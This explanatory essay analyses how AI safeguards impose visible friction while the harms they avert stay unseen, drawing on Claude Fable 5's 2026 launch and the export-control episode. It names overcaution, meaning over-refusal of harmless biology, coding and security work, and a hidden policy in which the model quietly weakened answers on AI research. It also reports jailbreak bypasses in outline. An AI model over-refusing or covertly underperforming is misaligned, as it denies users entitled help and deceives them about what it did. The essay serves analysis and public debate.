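# Why AI safeguards lose support when the harms they prevent stay invisible

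## What AI safeguards cost, what they prevent, and why only the cost is seen

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of an artificial intelligence system. Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use safeguards to keep people from getting help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons. Part of the burden falls on legitimate users, who face refused requests, worse answers, delays, lost privacy and paperwork. Together, these burdens are called safety friction. The benefit is harder to see because it consists of attacks that did not happen.

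Economists and disaster planners have long suspected that the better any kind of prevention works, the less people see a need for it. If they are right about AI too, users, companies and governments will weaken good safeguards because those safeguards work. But people may instead turn against a safeguard because it is clumsy, because it protects someone other than the people who put up with it, or because it prevents very little.

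### The main kinds of safeguard

The American company Anthropic has used all the main kinds of safeguards on its Claude models. It released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with unusually strict ones.

Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests. The model may also decline harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. A crime novelist who asks how a character might poison a rival, for example, can get the same refusal as someone planning a real poisoning.

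Classifiers are smaller automated systems, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look harmful. A classifier can err by blocking a harmless request (a false positive) or by letting a harmful one through (a false negative). The day after Claude Fable 5's release, The News International published *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026). AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* recounts a test in which Fable 5 refused a request for instructions on making anthrax and also a standard school biology question about mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

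Many such refusals were deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explains that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology it blocked almost every query, as it acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), because it judged that the alternative would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. A wide margin blocks many innocent people, especially because the base rate, the share of requests that are attempts at misuse, is low.

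When a safeguard blocks a request, the system can fall back on a less capable model instead of refusing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 handed certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who wanted help reading a lab result could therefore pay for the stronger model and get an answer from the weaker one. Safeguards can also lower published test scores. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the next version, Anthropic says that on one test of computer use it gave a zero to every task in which a safeguard intervened.

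Monitoring happens after the event, when staff and software search conversations for patterns of misuse, so the company has to store those conversations. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic decided to retain business customers' data for 30 days with Fable 5 and models of equal or greater capability. Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails* adds that the rule covered even firms with earlier agreements that Anthropic would store nothing. For a law firm with confidential files, this is a burden even if nobody ever opens the stored text. Anthropic later let eligible customers return to zero retention while it built a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

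An account ban shuts a user out of the service. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported 11.4 million bans, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026). The title begins with a word for "outrageous", and the article is about developers who had built their working lives around Claude and lost access to it.

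These numbers measure misuse poorly. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists opening an account from an unsupported location among the grounds for a ban. A single operation that copies a model's abilities on an industrial scale may run thousands of fake accounts. The reversals also undercount mistakes, since some people whom Anthropic wrongly banned never appealed.

Anthropic's identity check asks users for a physical government document and sometimes a live selfie, according to its *Identity verification on Claude*. It does not accept a student card, a scan or a driving licence stored on a phone, and a blurry photo is enough to fail. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026)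 reported that users complained Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified themselves with Russian documents.

Companies can reduce this friction through trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic runs one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. The vetting also adds friction, but for far fewer people.

### Harm that did not happen, and harm that nobody traced

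Averted harm is the difference between the harm that occurred and the harm that would have occurred without the safeguard:

averted harm = harm without the safeguard − harm with the safeguard

People can observe only the last quantity. They have to estimate the other, because it describes a world that doesn't exist.

The number of blocked requests doesn't show how much harm a safeguard prevented. Suppose a classifier blocks 1,000 requests for help with breaking into company networks. Students, security staff and curious people sent 900 of them. Would-be attackers sent the other 100, but 70 of those came from people who would have failed even with the model's help, and 20 from people who got the same help from another model and carried out their attacks anyway. The safeguard prevented ten attacks, but the company's log lists 1,000 blocked requests without showing which ten would have led to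 them.

Uplift and displacement explain the gap between the thousand and the ten. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other tools available. Displacement is when blocked users get the same help from another model or source. Where uplift is small or displacement is easy, even an accurate safeguard prevents little harm. According to Anthropic's assessments, Fable 5 gives significant uplift to someone trying to build a biological weapon, but the company argued the opposite about one cybersecurity case. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same ones. It still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and it concedes that this classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If the company's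 own tests are right, the block added very little protection and quite a lot of friction for users.

Harm can also be invisible when it happens but nobody connects it with AI. The victim of a fraudulent email, for example, may be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Untraced harm is easy to confuse with averted harm because neither appears in the public record of AI harm. But averted harm makes a good safeguard look unnecessary, while untraced harm makes a flawed safeguard look sound and the danger look smaller than it is.

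Untraced harm can also be investigated, unlike an attack that did not occur, because it leaves victims and sometimes records. A company that keeps its logs can match the victims with the records. Anthropic publishes reports on misuse that its staff have found in this way, including one on an espionage campaign that it calls the first reported case orchestrated by AI. Data retention, which business customers resented, is therefore one of the few safeguards that can produce visible evidence of the danger.

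A year without incidents may mean that the safeguards stopped the attackers, that there were hardly any attackers to stop, or that attacks succeeded without anyone noticing AI's role.

### The preparedness paradox and its relatives

Successful prevention makes the danger look as if it had never been serious. This idea, usually called the preparedness paradox, is much older than AI. The American general Omar Bradley used the phrase before Congress in 1949, but for a different problem, how to pay for an army large enough to be ready without bankrupting the country. The present meaning spread with the COVID-19 pandemic. A standard example is the Year 2000 problem, the fear that computers storing years as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Programmers repaired the systems in advance, little broke, and many people concluded that the repairs had been an overreaction.

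The economist Alex Tabarrok applied the idea to politics in a paper on pandemics, which he introduced in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025). The paper attributes poor preparation to ordinary incentives, such as those created by short-sighted voters and officials' fear of blame. One of its examples, also discussed in Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025), is the American national stockpile of protective equipment, which was badly inadequate when COVID-19 arrived.

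*The Prophet's Paradox*, an extract from a paper published on Marginal Revolution, argues that "the more the prophet is believed beforehand, the less they are credited afterward." Tabarrok asks how much credit the captain of the *Titanic* would have received for avoiding the iceberg. He also reports that a critic of the paper cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an example of exaggeration. The predicted wave of skin cancer did not come, and Tabarrok answers that this was partly because of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting chemicals.

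The preparedness paradox is about how serious a past danger looks. Tabarrok adds that people who feel officials overreacted to one danger will trust them less when the next one comes, so successful prevention reduces the support that later prevention needs.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, someone whose warning was wrong can also claim that the warning prevented it. Scientists could settle the question for ozone because they could measure the chemicals and the ozone directly. Without similar evidence for an AI safeguard, the prophet's paradox explains why the safeguard might look useless even if it works, but doesn't help us tell whether it works.

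In 1981, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the prevention paradox, a different idea with a confusingly similar name: a measure can do a great deal for a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Seat belts save many lives, yet nearly every driver who buckles up on a given day would have arrived safely anyway. The paradox arises from how risk is spread across a population. In figures Rose used, mothers under 30 had the lowest risk of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, about 0.7 in 1,000 births, but accounted for about half of all cases because there were so many of them. Cambridge Public Health's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* describes such a policy as brilliant for the population but only marginally useful to any individual.

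Rose's paradox would hold even if newspapers named every person whose life was saved. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* points out that the paradox can still weaken support, because a measure that asks many people to change their behaviour to prevent a few cases feels unrewarding to most of them. For AI safeguards, this competes with invisibility as an explanation for lost support. A biology student whose questions are blocked by a classifier gains almost nothing personally from a slightly lower risk of an engineered epidemic. If that is why the student objects, better proof of averted harm will change little, and more accurate classifiers or trusted access will do more. If the student objects because they doubt that the danger exists, proof might help.

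### What users, companies and the public can observe

Users see their own refusals and bans, and other people's in online forums, but they do not see what the same classifier refused to a criminal. Even this friction is visible only as far as the company discloses it. A user who isn't told that an answer was downgraded may blame the model or not notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026) that two days after Fable 5's release, following a backlash, Anthropic said it would now tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request over national security concerns. This disclosure is surely right, but it makes the burden of safeguards more visible without showing users the harm they prevent.

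Companies know much more, because they hold the logs and can count blocks, complaints and cancelled subscriptions. But if a blocked user closes the window, the company can't see whether they give up or open a competitor's model.

Voters and officials mostly see what is in the news, which is incidents when there are any and complaints when there are not. They depend on the companies and a few government testers to tell them what happens inside the safeguards. However, a demonstrated weakness can apparently be visible enough to make a government act before a disaster. The US government put export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release because Amazon researchers had reported a bypass, not because of an attack.

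### The claim as a chain

The claim that invisibility undermines AI safeguards runs through six steps. Each is a matter of fact, and each could turn out false.

1. The safeguard works. If it does not, it may be security theater, a measure that makes people feel safer while doing little to make them safer, and dropping it loses nothing.
2. People notice the cost and miss the benefit. This fails if a company can show the benefit convincingly, or if the friction is too slight for most users to care.
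3. Support falls as a result. People may go on backing prevention they cannot see at work, as many do with fire codes. Support may also fall for Rose's reason, or because the safeguard is bad.
4. The company or the government loosens the safeguard. Fewer blocks do not prove that this has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests while still generally catching harmful requests, and if so, users got relief at little cost in protection.
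5. Harm follows. It may not, if attackers are rare, if other safeguards hold, or if determined people were already using another model.
6. Support returns. For that, somebody has to trace the harm to AI and then to the missing safeguard. The public might instead blame the company, or call for some other measure that is easier to see and less useful.

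## Why almost everyone a safeguard stops is innocent

A safeguard that screens everybody to catch a few wrongdoers will mostly stop innocent people, even when it is very accurate. This shapes public opinion, because the people it stops are the ones who talk about it.

### Where the developer draws the line

A classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks. Lowering that threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones. No threshold eliminates both errors, because some harmless requests look just like harmful ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A question about those components could come from a pharmacologist or from someone planning a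 poisoning.

The right threshold for blocking a request depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a developer thinks missing a harmful request is ten times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block any request with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. If the request could contribute to an epidemic and the developer considers a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to about 1 in 10,000, so the system will block even requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless.

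Anthropic's diagram of its cybersecurity classifiers arranges requests from harmless through ambiguous to harmful. Looking for security holes in a program is ambiguous because both defenders and attackers do it, while asking for a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful. The classifiers are meant to block both kinds of request. A safety margin also blocks requests that look a little safer, to catch harmful ones that look safer than they are.

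The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard. Many jailbreaks work only for one narrow kind of request. If the margin is wide, an attacker who finds such a jailbreak may get only an answer that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that Amazon's researchers found was of this kind.

Keeping a safeguard secret can partly replace the margin. Anthropic at first hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which limited its use for developing frontier AI models. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2026) reposted, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers (Fortune, 2026), so some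 harmless users were probably blocked more often as a result.

A developer can cut false positives without letting more misuse through only by building a more accurate classifier or finding out more about who is asking. For its August 2026 biology update, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new data.

AI models differ a lot in how well their refusals separate dangerous material from harmless. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which models screened 100 stand-ins for toxins and 100 harmless biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to handle 57 of the toxin stand-ins and 37 of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. The screening was itself a safety check, so even refusals of the toxin stand-ins got in the way of it.

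### What happens when misuse is rare

Anthropic runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5, so the relevant base rate is the one for all users. The detection rate (the share of misuse that the safeguard blocks) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless use that it blocks) also determine how many blocks are correct.

share of blocks that hit misuse = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

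Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has 10 million sessions a day and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 100 malicious sessions, it blocks 95 and misses 5.
- Of the 9,999,900 harmless sessions, it blocks 99,999.

Fewer than one block in a thousand is correct. If every session belongs to a different person, the safeguard stops roughly 1,050 innocent people for each misuser.

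Cutting false positives by 85% would leave about 15,000 wrongful blocks a day, or about 160 innocent people for each misuser caught. Users would notice the difference, but more than 99% of blocks would still be mistakes. To make even half of them correct, the company would have to cut false positives by 99.9%, to about one harmless session in 105,000. Catching more misusers without reducing false positives would hardly change the ratio, since a classifier that caught all 100 would still stop 1,000 innocent people for each.

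The base rate is the least certain number here. If misuse were a hundred times as common, at 1 session in 1,000, the safeguard would still stop about ten innocent people for every misuser. Innocent people would be the majority of those stopped unless about 1 session in 100 were malicious, which is hard to believe of a service that millions of people use for homework and email.

The average also hides the effect of widening a safety margin. Suppose a narrower setting of the same classifier would have blocked 0.5% of harmless sessions and caught 90 misusers. Widening the margin then blocks another 50,000 harmless sessions a day to catch five more misusers, or 10,000 for each. That may be worth it if one of the five could start an epidemic, but probably not if they are all petty fraudsters. Low uplift and displacement further raise the number of innocent people stopped per attack prevented.

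People may accept many wrongful stops if they believe the danger is real. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) used short hypothetical scenarios to ask passengers about the European Union's automated screening of travel records. It estimated that they would consider a false positive rate of up to 12.7% justifiable for air travel. At that rate, officials across the EU would have to check about 140,000 people a day by hand. The estimate is rough because "false positive" is easy to misunderstand and because it is easier to approve of checks in a survey than to be checked.

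### Published error rates and what they count

Developers report error rates in several units, which are easy to mix up. The table gives figures for Anthropic's classifiers, newest first. The 0.05% and 0.38-point figures come from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

| Published | Safeguard | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Fable 5's retrained biology classifier | about 85% lower | biology-related fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
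| June 2026 | Fable 5's limits on AI development | about 0.03% | all affected traffic, an estimate that Fortune reported |
| June 2026 | Fable 5's visible classifiers at launch | under 5% | sessions with any fallback, in Anthropic's early data |
| 2026 | second-generation classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% | harmless queries refused during one month |
| 2025 | first-generation classifiers | 0.38 points higher | extra refusals in a sample of conversations |

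Only the 0.05% is a false positive rate as the formula defines it. If the imaginary service had that rate and still caught 95 misusers, it would stop about 53 innocent people for each misuser caught. The second-generation system lowers the rate by checking in two stages. A test that uses little compute screens everything, and a more powerful classifier rechecks whatever that test flags. It is acceptable for the first test to be wrong quite often, because it doesn't refuse anybody by itself.

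The figures for sessions and traffic include correct blocks as well as mistakes. They also look more different from the 0.05% than they really are. For example, a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests, independently each time, will interrupt about 5% of sessions that are 100 requests long.

The 85% is a relative change in fallbacks. Anthropic's announcement gives neither the starting rate nor a false negative rate, so readers can't tell how many people the classifier still stops or how much misuse it now misses. The 0.38-point increase is also weak evidence, because it amounts to about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic tested and was not statistically significant. When the company later described the 0.05% as an 87% drop, it was comparing that figure with an increase that chance could explain.

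Averages over all traffic include millions of people who never go near a sensitive subject, so a safeguard can be almost unnoticeable on average and still make a model close to useless for a chemist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first-generation system, reports a false positive rate of 1.5% on a set of fairly basic chemistry questions and 26% on graduate-level ones. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a graduate-level science test from 93% to 56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

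### How people react when a model refuses

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time, and refusals on ethical or safety grounds won 8%. Against an ordinary answer, such refusals won only 4%. Refusals did better, winning 16%, when the model lacked the information or ability to answer.

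An automated moderation tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of these were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time when the tool had flagged the prompt and 7% when it had not. This suggests that a few users accept a refusal when they can see the reason for it.

Arena voters see a refusal next to another model's response, which may make it look worse than it would alone. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) studied how people behaved in ordinary conversations. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment, checking in logs from 15 models whether users sent another message after the first response.

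A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect of refusals, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model does. For the model Koala-13b, the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 3 after Kireyev adjusted for the content of the prompts, and the remaining 3 points could have been due to chance. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal clearly lowered the share of users who continued, by 3 to 17 points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The other six cases showed no clear effect. These logs come from older models and from sites popular with enthusiasts and testers, so the effect may be larger or smaller in today's products. Kireyev also looked only at prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, and some of those refusals were surely correct.

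People's reactions to a refusal depend a good deal on its wording. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 Americans eight exchanges each. Participants read a neutral question and imagined having a harmless or malicious motive for asking it. They then saw a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something safer, a partial answer or a full answer, and rated it on seven-point scales. They liked full answers best, whichever motive they had been given. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable detail, lowered positive ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals with a reason and offers of something safer fell in between.

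However, people may have liked the partial answer partly because they didn't realise that the model had refused. Zheng and colleagues define a partial answer as one that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague, without any indication that information is being withheld. Anthropic apologised for hiding a safeguard from its users, and a company that relied on vague answers would be doing something similar. An openly partial answer might be less popular, but the experiment didn't test one.

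Explanations are more honest, but they seem to work only when refusals are rare. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. Depending on the group, zero, two or four of these were refusals, given with or without a reason. Giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when there were two, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants were also more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones.

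The refusals in this experiment were about missing or conflicting information, not misuse. Going by Pasch's results, people would probably have liked safety refusals even less. If the pattern also holds for safety refusals, explanations will help an ordinary user who hits a block once a month but do little for a biologist who hits one on nearly every question. The biologist needs a better classifier or trusted access.

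*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, found that people's experience of a refusal began before the conversation and continued after the refusal itself. It suggests looking beyond how a refusal is worded, and recommends telling users in advance what a model won't do and continuing to support them after it refuses. This matters more to someone in distress than to someone asking for a joke.

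None of these experiments tested a fallback. Anthropic describes an answer from the weaker model as a far better experience than a refusal, which is probably true for most questions. But performance still suffers on hard tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of AI agents in which Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much performance is lost.

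### Who complains and who leaves

An innocent user whom a safeguard has blocked three times has seen it make three mistakes. Their experience would have been the same whether the safeguard caught everyone misusing the service or no one.

Other people's stories don't supply the missing evidence. If one in a hundred of the people blocked in the earlier example complained in public, there would be about 1,000 complaints from innocent users and perhaps one from a misuser, who would claim to be innocent too. These complaints could mislead people even if no innocent user exaggerated. The innocent users would be right about their own cases and right that most blocks are mistakes, but they couldn't know how much harm the few correct blocks prevented.

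Complaints also miss much of the harm from refusals, because many users stop writing instead of objecting. In the cases where Kireyev found an effect, the extra people who stopped after a refusal sent no further message in that conversation, not even to object. Kireyev did not track whether they came back to the service, and some may have gone elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, estimated from Arena votes that strict refusals by the leading companies let weaker open models compete for risky prompts.

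The behavior of users who stay can also be misleading. In one group in Kireyev's data, people seemed to write more after a refusal. Kireyev found that 78% of their messages containing text repeated or escalated the request the model had just refused. A company that only counted messages would have mistaken this for engagement. Complaints are also hard to interpret, because a fall in their number might mean that a classifier has improved or that the people it annoyed most have left.

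## What happened when AI safeguards were tightened in 2026

Complaints that AI models refuse too much predate the current models. In 2023 users mocked Meta's Llama 2 for refusing to explain how to "kill" a computer process, and when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it admitted that earlier versions had often refused harmless requests. Those refusals were mostly unintended results of training, but in 2026 Anthropic tightened its safeguards deliberately, first in April and much further in June. The US government then intervened because it thought the safeguards were still too weak.

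### Claude Opus 4.7 in April

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 with safeguards that blocked cybersecurity requests. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had no such safeguards, and developers soon noticed the change. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register, describes blocks on ordinary programming conversations, structural biology and teaching materials for cybersecurity. Claude also refused some prompts written in Russian. Anthropic had given some users exemptions for security work, but these did not apply when they used the model through the API, the interface that lets other software call it directly.

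The Register's evidence included complaints on GitHub, where developers report faults in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code. Reports of wrongful blocks there had climbed since October 2025 and passed 30 in April. This count is a poor measure of how often the safeguard made mistakes. It would rise if Claude Code gained users, or if one complaint encouraged other people to post theirs. The rise began six months before Opus 4.7 came out, and the April count includes the first half of the month, before the release. The count also leaves out people who were blocked but didn't report it.

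Claude had other problems in April too. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) noted that Opus 4.7 followed weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly got worse. Anthropic later traced problems in Claude Code to three separate issues, which it had resolved by April 20. One began on March 4, when the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, but their complaints were about poor performance, not safeguards.

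Better evidence comes from Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies. In a thread on its forum, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on Cursor's behalf said that Opus 4.7 had noticeably stricter filters than 4.6 and that many customers were getting false positives on legitimate code. Cursor had an interest in showing that the fault wasn't its own, but it could also see the errors many customers were getting. The reply suggested switching to another model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

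### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave selected security partners a less restricted version of the same model, called Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions but blocked almost every biology question.

Independent testers triggered the safeguards far more often than the average user. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, difficult tasks, the figure was about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These numbers are compatible with Anthropic's average because testers deliberately choose hard technical questions.

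Anthropic's own apps used the fallback automatically, but developers using the API got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

The safeguards hindered some people who were defending computer systems. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on detecting and investigating break-ins. According to CSO's article, reposted on longform.social, if other testers had the same experience, the classifiers were probably reacting to the whole subject of cybersecurity instead of separating defence from attack. Even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

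Karpathy hoped Anthropic would tune the safeguards over time, as the company had promised in its launch announcement. Neither questioned whether a model this capable needed safeguards.

### The hidden limit on AI research

People reacted most angrily to a restriction that Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5's 319-page system card, where Anthropic describes its safety tests, disclosed in one paragraph that the model would, without telling users, deliberately weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic argued that the restriction would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms of use.

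The backlash began within hours of the release, when few of the critics can have run into the restriction, and those who had could not have known it. They were objecting to what they had read, so the backlash is a poor fit for the idea that people turn against safeguards because they feel the drawbacks and can't see the benefits. They objected mainly to the secrecy and to who gained. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, called the company "anti-science".

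Goldman reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. This criticism is more serious than a complaint about false positives because if people come to believe that safeguards exist to hold back competitors, they may also doubt safeguards against biological weapons.

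Within two days Anthropic apologised, saying it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but promised to make it visible. Flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as they did in biology and cybersecurity, and developers using the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison wrote that Anthropic would do better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### The export-control order

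While users were complaining that the safeguards blocked too much, the government learned that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to provide information about cyberattacks that it was supposed to withhold. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarizes media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on June 11.

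At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department placing both models under export controls, the rules that restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The controls also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

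Officials and the company disagree about what led to this. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes a person close to the company saying the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

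It's also hard to establish what the government had seen. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government did not publish the order. Semafor reported that some in the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Four House members, two from each party, wrote to ask what risk the department had seen, according to the office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, one of the four.

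The fullest official answer came at a July hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But according to Anthropic, researchers from that centre tested both Fable 5's original safeguards and the improved ones and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still leave too much risk in a very dangerous model, but outsiders can't tell whether they are without seeing the evaluation.

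Politics may also have played a part. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors, after the company refused contract terms allowing the military to use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. Ball said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness on national security.

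The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

### Opposite pressures in the same week

Within four days of the launch, users were pushing Anthropic to loosen its safeguards and the government was pushing it to tighten them. Users had seen false positives, and officials had seen what they took to be a false negative. Neither side had seen the safeguards stop an attack, and the only public sign of an attack getting through was the unexplained suspicion about China.

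According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique had reached only into the safety margin. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the government was alarmed by something close to the routine security work that users wanted Anthropic to allow. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can check the comparison with other models.

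In its June 12 statement, Anthropic cited its users' complaints as a sign that the safeguards were strong. Complaints are weak evidence of that, because a safeguard can annoy thousands of students and still miss a skilled attacker.

The government got its way first, because it could close the product and users could only complain or leave. The stronger pressure was to tighten safeguards, and one demonstration by a trusted company seems to have been enough to set it off. This fits poorly with a simple version of the theory that safeguards lose support because their benefits are invisible, which predicts pressure to loosen them as long as nothing terrible has happened. Visibility still mattered, because officials reacted to a failure that somebody could show them, and nobody could have shown them a safeguard's success in the same way.

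The shutdown was far more disruptive than any classifier. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, even to people whose requests it had never refused. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. European politicians concluded that they depended too much on American technology, and they were angry less about safeguards than about a foreign government's power to switch off a tool they relied on. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that the order could make AI companies less willing to be open with the government. That would harm safety, since officials learn about weaknesses partly from the companies.

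### Did the safeguards become weaker or more precise?

Anthropic relaxed the safeguards twice over the summer. On August 7 it announced the biology classifier that cut fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. On September 1 it released Fable 5.1, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

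The biology change seems mostly to have made the safeguards more precise. The rewritten rules separated out harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, understanding symptoms and studying for a course. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. However, Anthropic's diagram of the change shows a narrower safety margin. A narrower margin alone would reduce fallbacks, and the 85% figure doesn't show how much each change contributed.

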